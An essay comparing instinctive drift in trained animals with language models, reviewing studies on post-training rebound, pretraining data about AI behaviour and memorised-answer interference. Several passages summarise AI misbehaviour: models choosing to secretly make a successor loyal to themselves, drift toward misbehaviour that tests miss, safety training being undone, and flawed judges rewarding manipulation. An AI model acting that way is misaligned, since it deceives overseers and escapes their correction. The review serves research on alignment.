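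To test resistance, Ji and colleagues trained three base models on written examples and saved a copy of each model after each third of the examples. They collected the copies' replies to new prompts, then trained earlier copies on later copies' replies (forwards) and later copies on earlier copies' replies (backwards). The training error was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096, and most errors were between 0.15 and 0.3. They conclude that going backwards is easier than going forwards. But the two directions use different text, and some text is harder for any model to predict. If the later copies wrote more varied replies, the forward error would be higher even if neither direction were easier.

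To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their positivity fell faster and they ended up more negative. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model approaching its pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern when they trained models on safe replies and then on unsafe ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

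These results show how fast a model changes, but they do not meet the Brelands' standard, because the second round of training taught the opposite of the first. This is like no longer feeding the pig for carrying coins and feeding it for rooting instead. After that change, we would expect the pig to root.

### A rebound that does not depend on pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound from the model's current behaviour alone. They define a score *S*, the probability that the model gives a reply of the desired kind. In the simplest case, each reply is a single token and training on one reply affects the others only because the probabilities must add up to 1. A small step of training on examples then changes *S* in proportion to

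*S*(1 − *S*) × [*D* − *S* × *C*₊ + (1 − *S*) × *C*₋]

*D* measures how much better the training examples match the model's desired replies than its other replies. *C*₊ measures how concentrated the desired replies are. It is the sum of the squares of their shares, so it is 1 if the model always uses the same desired reply and 0.1 if it uses ten desired replies equally often. *C*₋ is the same measure for the other replies. The two terms after *D* are the rebound.

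| Score *S* | Desired replies | Other replies | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | One stock reply | Ten equally likely | −0.89 |
| 0.9 | Ten equally likely | Ten equally likely | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | Ten equally likely | Ten equally likely | 0 |
| 0.1 | Ten equally likely | Ten equally likely | +0.08 |

When both kinds of reply are equally varied, the rebound lowers a high score and raises a low one. The rebound is much stronger when the model has only one desired reply.

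The formula also shows that this rebound is not drift, because the score falls back only when the training examples change. If training continues on desired replies, in the same proportions as the model already gives them, *D* equals *C*₊ and the expression in brackets becomes (1 − *S*)(*C*₊ + *C*₋). This is positive until *S* reaches 1, so the score keeps rising.

Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on three base models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Models that had learned to give bad advice stopped doing so within a few steps of training on good advice. Ji's theory can explain this too, since a base model does not usually give such bad advice. Another result is harder to explain with the theory: models trained on a narrow set of safe replies, in the extreme case a single sentence, lost their safe behaviour faster than models trained on varied replies to the same prompts. This happened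 even when the later training consisted of everyday instructions unrelated to safety.

A model that has gone back to its old behaviour still retains some effect of the training in between. Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction, trained them back until their scores matched the starting level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned. The researchers also measured the probability that the trained-back models assigned to the first round's examples. In one run of the safety experiment, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the base model, −1.152 for the model trained back after a first round of 128 steps, and −1.041 for the model trained back after a first round of 1,024 steps.

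The comparison with the base model is not quite fair, because the base model had been through neither round, and the second round used the same kind of prompts as the first. Comparing short and long first rounds gives better evidence. The difference was about 12 per cent more probability per token in the safety experiment, but only 2 per cent with film reviews. Some of that difference could arise because a model with a longer first round may also have needed a longer second one to bring it back.

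Animals likewise relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it. Elasticity and its trace therefore correspond to extinction and relearning in conditioning, not to instinctive drift. The theory and experiments also cover only training on written examples, and Huang and colleagues leave training by reward to future work.

### Later training on something else

Developers often train a finished model on new, harmless tasks. This is a little closer to drift, because nobody is training against the old behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two aligned models on 3,000 everyday instructions, chosen in several ways. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each resulting model was from the pretrained model and from the aligned one.

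| Model | Examples used | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Those calling for the largest weight changes | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Those calling for moderate changes | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Those calling for the largest weight changes | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Those calling for moderate changes | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples that required the largest changes left both models closer to their pretrained versions, though the Llama model was still much closer to its aligned version. Many of these examples required a very short answer where an aligned model would write at length, so some of the apparent return to pretraining may be a change of style.

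The training had stopped rewarding the old behaviour, so losing it is more like forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old learning that is no longer practised.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in an Alignment Forum post, discuss a hypothesis that comes closer to the Brelands' standard. It holds that a well-behaved model will drift into misbehaviour after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour with imperfect tests. But the model would drift towards misbehaviour that the tests miss, so it would lose no reward, and the drift need not come from its pretraining. Their small experiment tested only what happens when developers stop selecting for good behaviour. One model hardly changed, and another got worse and then better again. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current models.

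A comment on the post points out that if a model starts to behave badly because developers rewarded it for completing tasks, it has not drifted, because the developers rewarded the wrong goal.

### Dispositions that survive post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's added documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well.

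In the test, the models chose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, but not those in a second set taken from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
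|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When tested with a system prompt (an instruction placed before each question), the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary pretraining.

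The model that had read about badly behaved AI finished better than the ordinary model, with or without the system prompt. It should have finished worse if post-training merely weakened whatever disposition a model started with. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. But when they added such documents only late in the base model's training, they found increases in bad choices that lasted through post-training.

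Timing is also a problem for the compression argument, in which only the amount of text matters. After post-training, a model trained on documents about good behaviour throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2 per cent of the time. A model given about a tenth as many of these documents, in the last 1 per cent of base-model training, did so 15.2 per cent of the time. The theorem does not explain why so much less text worked nearly as well.

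None of this is drift, in which an animal learns a behaviour for reward and then loses it, because the models never earned reward by acting. Their post-training consisted of 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxic language, not the situations in the test, so the models had hardly practised the good choice. A closer animal comparison would be a pig that still roots after being taught an unrelated behaviour, such as sitting.

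The model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI behaved slightly worse after post-training, which moved it further from its pretraining. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each model, and they do not know whether the differences would remain after training by reward.

### When text prediction gets in the way

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) described a different way pretraining might interfere with a task. A model trained to predict text learns to favour probable text, so it should do better when the right answer is a probable string of words and when the task is common, even if neither affects the steps required.

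A shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, is a good test because the decoding steps are the same whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a very strange one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tried such ciphers on o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. It correctly decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable.

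On the simpler tests, o1 handled rare tasks about as well as common ones, unlike earlier models. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, o1 did worse on the rare ones. For example, when all the words in a list began with *i*, it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

This habit comes closer to the Brelands' standard than elasticity does. It comes from pretraining, causes wrong answers, and persists in o1 despite a lot of reward training. But o1 was less affected than earlier models, so reward training probably weakened the habit, whereas the pigs' rooting grew stronger with training. McCoy and colleagues also tested only the finished model, so they could not have seen performance decline during training.

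Newer models still show this tendency. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any particular shift, but each model gave some shifts a clearly higher probability than others, and the favoured shifts differed between models.

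Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The models solved 84.9 per cent of the originals but only 50.7 per cent of the altered riddles, while people solved 50.5 per cent of the originals and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. Nine out of ten of the models' wrong answers to the altered riddles relied on a trick.

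Asking how something ordinary is possible invites the reader to look for a trick, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because people read the same questions. Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well each model could complete the original riddles word for word from their opening lines. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

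Mathematics problems show the same kind of interference. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a version of the Monty Hall problem (the game-show puzzle about whether to switch doors) in which the usual answer is wrong. Several models still gave it. In *ReverseMath* (2026), researchers rewrote known problems to ask for a different quantity. One model worked out the correct new answer, −1, then replaced it with 20, the answer to the original problem. Models made this mistake less often on problems from newer collections, which they are less likely to have seen in training.

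Letting a model reason for longer does not reliably help. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on questions such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. GPT-5.4 got 70.7 per cent right without extended reasoning and 74.0 per cent with it, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved by a similar amount, to 80.3 per cent. Scores fell in some categories, but each category had only five questions, so the drops may not mean much. Tang had no human results for comparison.

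The interference seems to be shrinking. The older GPT-4o scored only 39.7 per cent on Tang's questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles correctly. Fascendini and colleagues tested every model without extended reasoning, so their figures may overstate the problem in normal use.

Of the animals in the experiments, the Brelands' raccoon most resembles these models. It had trouble letting go of the coin from its first attempts to put it in the box. In both cases, a strong existing habit interferes with the task. None of the experiments on models shows one mastering the altered problems for a reward and then going back to the familiar answers.

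### An experiment that would decide

A test for drift has to follow one rewarded response through a long period of unchanged training. The maths experiments of Yue and colleagues come fairly close, and they show no decline in the share of problems solved in a single attempt. But unlike the Brelands' tasks, where the rewarded response competed with an instinct, their task did not reward answers that went against a strong habit from pretraining.

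Shift ciphers could supply that conflict. An experimenter could choose hidden messages that each differ by one word from a very common sentence, so that a model in the habit of predicting text would tend to write the common sentence instead. A program would give a reward of 1 for an exact answer and 0 for anything else, so the model would have no flawed judge to exploit. The experimenter would train the model until its success levelled off, then continue for many times as long with the same kind of puzzle, reward and settings. If the model drifted, its success would fall from its peak, and it would answer with the common sentence more and more often.

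A fall in success alone would not show that the model had drifted back toward its pretraining, because long training runs can also break down for technical reasons, such as update steps that are too large. To check for this, the experimenter would train another copy on equally difficult ciphers that hide random letters, so that no familiar sentence competes with the answer. If both copies got worse, the cause would probably be a general breakdown.

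Another network with the same design should be pretrained on text in which the odd sentences are common and the common ones odd. If it drifted towards the originally odd sentences when rewarded for the originally common ones, pretraining would be the likely source of the drift, as the species was in the Brelands' two coin acts. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether the result was reliable.

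The argument about slopes suggests that ordinary reward training would not produce drift in this experiment. A more promising version would keep training the model on ordinary text while rewarding it for the ciphers, which would add something like the pigs' Pavlovian learning. If the text training had a fixed weight, it would probably just hold the model to a lower level of success, as a fixed Pavlovian weight did for Dayan's simulated pigeons. The experimenter might have to increase that weight during training to make success rise and then fall, whereas the pigs started rooting without anyone having to change anything.

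## Is pretraining to a network what evolution is to an animal?

Nobody has shown a language model drifting as the pigs did, but there is an argument by analogy for expecting similar limits. Evolution gave animals dispositions that limit what they can learn from reward. If pretraining does for a network what evolution did for animals, it should also limit what the network can learn from reward.

The first premise is true, with the qualification that evolved dispositions also make some learning much easier, as when a rat learns to avoid a poison after one meal. Researchers disagree about the second premise. Even if it is true, the conclusion follows only if pretraining shares the features of evolution that produce the limits.

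### A crude substitute for evolution

A zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so of its birth. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, argues that it can't have learned this from scratch, because a newborn that twitched its muscles at random, as an untrained network would, wouldn't get very far. Its brain must start with good connections that evolution found. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because developers can't rerun evolution, but they can also give a network a good starting point by training it on an enormous amount of text.

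In his early years at OpenAI, Andrej Karpathy worked on an agent that learned to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without pretraining. It pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models. The analogy with evolution is good in this respect, because pretraining makes success common enough for reward to strengthen it.

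Karpathy says much more about what pretraining makes possible than about what it prevents. He suggested in 2025 that agents rely too much on what they remember and might do better with less knowledge. That is consistent with the behavior of the models that gave the usual answers to altered riddles, but he offered it as a hunch.

### Sutton's objections

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that imitating text is the wrong place to start. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that animals learn by predicting what will happen and trying things out, and that nothing in nature resembles training on examples of the correct action. Karpathy agrees that animals don't learn this way. They may watch one another, but nobody moves their limbs for them. The monkeys that learned to fear snakes from a film fit this account, because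 they picked up a fear rather than a set of movements to copy.

This is a good objection to comparing pretraining with a squirrel's own learning, but a weaker one to comparing it with evolution, which happens over many generations.

Sutton also denies that pretraining supplies prior knowledge. He argues that a prior belief is a first guess about something that can turn out true or false, and that predicting text defines no right thing to say. That may be so during pretraining, but once a developer defines a reward, the base model's probabilities become guesses that the reward can confirm or correct. If training also penalizes moving away from the base model, the formula for the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs. The base model's probability takes the place of the prior, and the factor that depends on reward takes the place of the evidence.

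Sutton's remaining objection supports the argument's conclusion. He says that methods that start from human knowledge have always lost in the end to methods that learn from experience. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned first from over 160,000 human games and then from more than 100 million games against itself (Buckner, 2021, *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*). Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and beat it. The human games may have limited what AlphaGo could learn from winning, though Patel points out that the two programs also had different architectures. Go is also unusually easy to learn from scratch, because one side always wins when a program plays itself, so even random play earns rewards. A network with random weights would practically never be rewarded for a correct proof.

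### How much a genome can hold

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from wiring in place at or soon after birth. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

But a genome is far too small to list the connections in a large brain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, while a full list of the connections in the cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. The genome must instead contain rules for building a brain. In a worm with only 302 neurons, however, the genome could hold the wiring table many times over.

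Pretraining has no such bottleneck. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the interviewer, Patel, calculates that a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stores about 0.07 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. That comes to about 10¹² bits, a thousand times as much as the genome, and all of it goes directly into the finished network. Patel suggests that evolution provides a way of learning, whereas pretraining provides knowledge. Karpathy answers that pretraining provides both, because a network that learns to predict text also picks up general procedures for solving problems.

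This difference affects what kind of habit can interfere with reward. A newborn rat is ready to connect tastes with illness, but it has no list of poisons. A model that says the cowboy's horse is called Sunday has memorised a particular riddle. A developer can train against one such riddle fairly easily, but a model has memorised a great many things.

A small genome can still carry a specific skill, as Shuvaev and colleagues showed with networks that recognise handwritten digits. The main network had about 600,000 weights, and a second network with about 2,000 acted as its genome. Given the labels of any two units in the main network, the second network produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the main network on digits, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used the imperfect copy as the main network's next starting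 point. Eventually, the small network could build a main network that recognised 94 per cent of new digits before it had any training, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 98 per cent after full training.

When the researchers trained the digit network to recognise pictures of clothing, it learned a little more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. They then trained a larger network to recognise house numbers, starting from weights learned on photographs of objects such as aeroplanes and cats. Inheriting only the first two layers helped it, but inheriting only the last two made it learn more slowly than starting with random weights. An inherited starting point can therefore help or hinder later learning, depending on which part of the network it shapes. However, these networks learned from labelled pictures rather than rewards, and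 the inherited weights at worst slowed learning without preventing it.

### Where evolution ends and a lifetime begins

Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, suggests that training a network from scratch is more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. He also calls evolution a pre-trained model that determines what an animal cannot learn, and notes that laboratory scientists have to fit their tasks to the species. Both comparisons seem to support the analogy, but the first makes it harder to say what in a network corresponds to an animal's lifetime.

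Reward training, like pretraining, sets the weights that every copy of the finished model starts with. If setting those weights is the network's evolution, then reward training is its last stage. A lifetime would correspond to in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt without any change to its weights. Patel makes this comparison himself. On this reading, training a pig is the wrong comparison for reward training. Food rewards could not stop a pig from rooting at coins, but natural selection could presumably produce pigs that do not root, given enough generations.

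Neither reading fits completely, because evolution and learning change different things in an animal. Training a pig changes its brain but not its genes. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope stresses that what a generation learns during its lifetime is lost when it dies. In a network, pretraining and reward training change the same weights, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. Reward training resembles learning within a lifetime because it comes after pretraining, but it resembles evolution because its effects are passed on to every copy of the network.

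### One set of weights

This shared set of weights may be the most important difference for instinctive drift. If a separate Pavlovian pull acts on real animals, as in Dayan's model, rewarding the trained response leaves part of what controls their behaviour unchanged. In a network, reward training can alter any weight, including those that store a habit from pretraining. A habit may still survive because it never reduces the model's reward or because training stops too soon.

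Brains also change in a more restricted way than artificial networks. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, explains that the strength of a synapse, the connection between two neurons, depends on the activity of the neuron before it, the state of the neuron after it and sometimes a chemical signal. In an artificial network, by contrast, the change in one weight can depend on all the other weights. Meister expects the brain's rule to strongly limit what an animal can learn.

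Meister's survey of experiments shows how much the content of a task can affect learning. Mice learn a route through a labyrinth, which involves about nine bits of information, after about ten rewards. They need about 10,000 trials to learn to turn a wheel left or right according to where a picture appears, and even then are right only 85 per cent of the time. Meister suggests that the mouse finds the wheel task implausible. If an animal considers a rule 1,000 times less likely than an ordinary one, it should need 1,000 times stronger evidence.

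That can't be the whole explanation, because evidence from separate trials multiplies. If each trial only doubled the rule's odds against its rivals, ten trials would overcome initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Implausibility alone would require thousands of trials only if each trial gave the mouse almost no evidence. The slowness more likely comes from the limits of the brain's learning rule. If so, much of what makes arbitrary tasks hard for animals has no counterpart in a network, however strong its pretraining.

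### Survival and text

Evolution and pretraining also favour different things. Natural selection acts on what happens to an animal, including what it learns, as it did on the fruit flies that evolved to learn from the more reliable cue. A network in pretraining is never fed or poisoned. Because its predictions do not affect which text comes next, Sutton denies that predicting text is a goal.

Pretraining may still link some kinds of prompt with some kinds of reply, but there is no reason to expect these links to match what later earns reward. Pretraining also doesn't select networks for how well they learn from reward afterwards, though people do some of that selecting. Sutton says that when networks generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they found something that worked.

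Developers can also change the pretraining data and start again, as Tice and colleagues did when they varied the text about AI. The Brelands could not change the evolutionary history that led their pigs to root for food. Pretraining is therefore a fixed limit only for a developer who must use a given base model, although replacing a large one is expensive.

### Evolving the starting point

Two groups of simulations have tested more directly how an evolved starting point affects learning. Both concern the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Learning can help an incomplete instinct evolve, because an animal can learn what the instinct lacks. But learning takes time and involves mistakes, so in a stable environment evolution should gradually replace it with instinct.

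In *How to Shift Bias* (1996), Turney simulated this with a population of 1,000 over 10,000 generations. Each individual had to sort 32 items into two classes and scored nothing unless it got them all right. It inherited a guess for each item and also had a teacher, who was occasionally wrong. When the teacher contradicted a guess, the individual followed its guess with probability *s*, the strength of its bias.

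At the start, half of the inherited guesses are wrong. If we ignore the teacher's mistakes, an individual gets an item right with probability 1 − *s*/2, and all 32 with probability

(1 − *s*/2)³²

The table combines this calculation with Turney's results for a teacher who was wrong 1 per cent of the time. An individual that relies entirely on correct inherited guesses has an average fitness of 1.

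| Strength of the bias, *s* | Calculated chance of a perfect score at the start | First generation with average fitness above 0.5 | Final average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.25 | 1 in 72 | 24 | 0.77 |
| Always 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 208 | 0.84 |
| Always 0.75 | 1 in 3.4 million | 6,443 | 0.91 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 over 5,000 generations | Certain | 1 | 0.98 |

A strong bias slowed the population down while the guesses were wrong, because individuals ignored a teacher who was usually right. Later, when the guesses were correct, it protected them from the teacher's mistakes. Turney also let the strength of the bias evolve freely, and it fell at first and then rose. When he started this population with mostly strong biases, the first success came in generation 559 instead of generation 5, but the population ended up about equally fit.

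Midler and Pan Vazquez used real networks and included a task with reward. In each generation they trained every network briefly and selected parents by how well they performed afterwards. The offspring inherited the parents' weights from before the training, with small random changes, so evolution could favour networks that learned well but could not pass on what they had learned.

In the reward task, a network pushed a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earned one point per time step up to 1,000. Ordinary reward training and ordinary evolution, which selects networks on their performance without training them, both reached the maximum. After 2,000 generations of selection for learning, a network scored 5.28 on average before further training, compared with 6.88 for an untrained one. Its choices of direction still agreed with those of the successful networks more often than chance,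 which the researchers take as a sign of hidden learning.

A low score before training doesn't show that the evolved network learns badly, because it was selected for its score after training. A better test would have been to train it further with reward and measure how fast it improved. The paper reports such a test only for the other task, in which networks learned facts about plants and animals from labelled examples. There, 4,000 generations of evolution reduced the training needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148, although the networks' error before training had not fallen.

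Shuvaev and colleagues got almost the opposite result. Their networks were good at a task from the start but learned no faster afterwards. The difference makes sense because their method favoured performance at birth, while the other favoured performance after training. On Seligman's scale, the first resembles instinct and the second preparedness. Pretraining is closer to the first method because it scores a network only on how well it already predicts text, though Karpathy may be right that it also produces useful ways of learning.

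An evolved starting point can make learning about ten times faster, at least on the task the learner's ancestors faced. None of these experiments found a behaviour that could no longer be taught with reward.

### Priors that protect

In Turney's simulation, a correct bias protected individuals from a teacher's mistakes. A good disposition from pretraining could similarly protect a language model from a flawed reward. Suppose a judge mistakenly gives manipulative replies 0.5 more reward than honest ones, and the weight β on the penalty for diverging from the starting model is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a manipulative reply by e⁵, or about 148. If one in ten of the starting model's replies is manipulative, training raises the share to 94 per cent, but if one in a million is, the share rises to only about 0.015 per cent.

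The same arithmetic works against a developer when the good reply is rare, because a prior has the same effect whether the reward is good or bad.

Much of this protection comes from the penalty. Without it, a bad reply stays rare only until training happens to sample and reward it, so developers who rely on a good starting disposition still have to correct the reward.

Turney's results suggest that a strong prior is worth having only once it is known to be right. A developer might apply this by testing a model's dispositions first and raising β only if they are good. But the simulation included neither reward nor a learner that could behave differently when tested, so it doesn't show that this would work. It may also be hard to predict which pretraining data will produce the best disposition after post-training. For example, Tice and colleagues pretrained a model on text about badly behaved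 AI, and after post-training it behaved better than the ordinary one.
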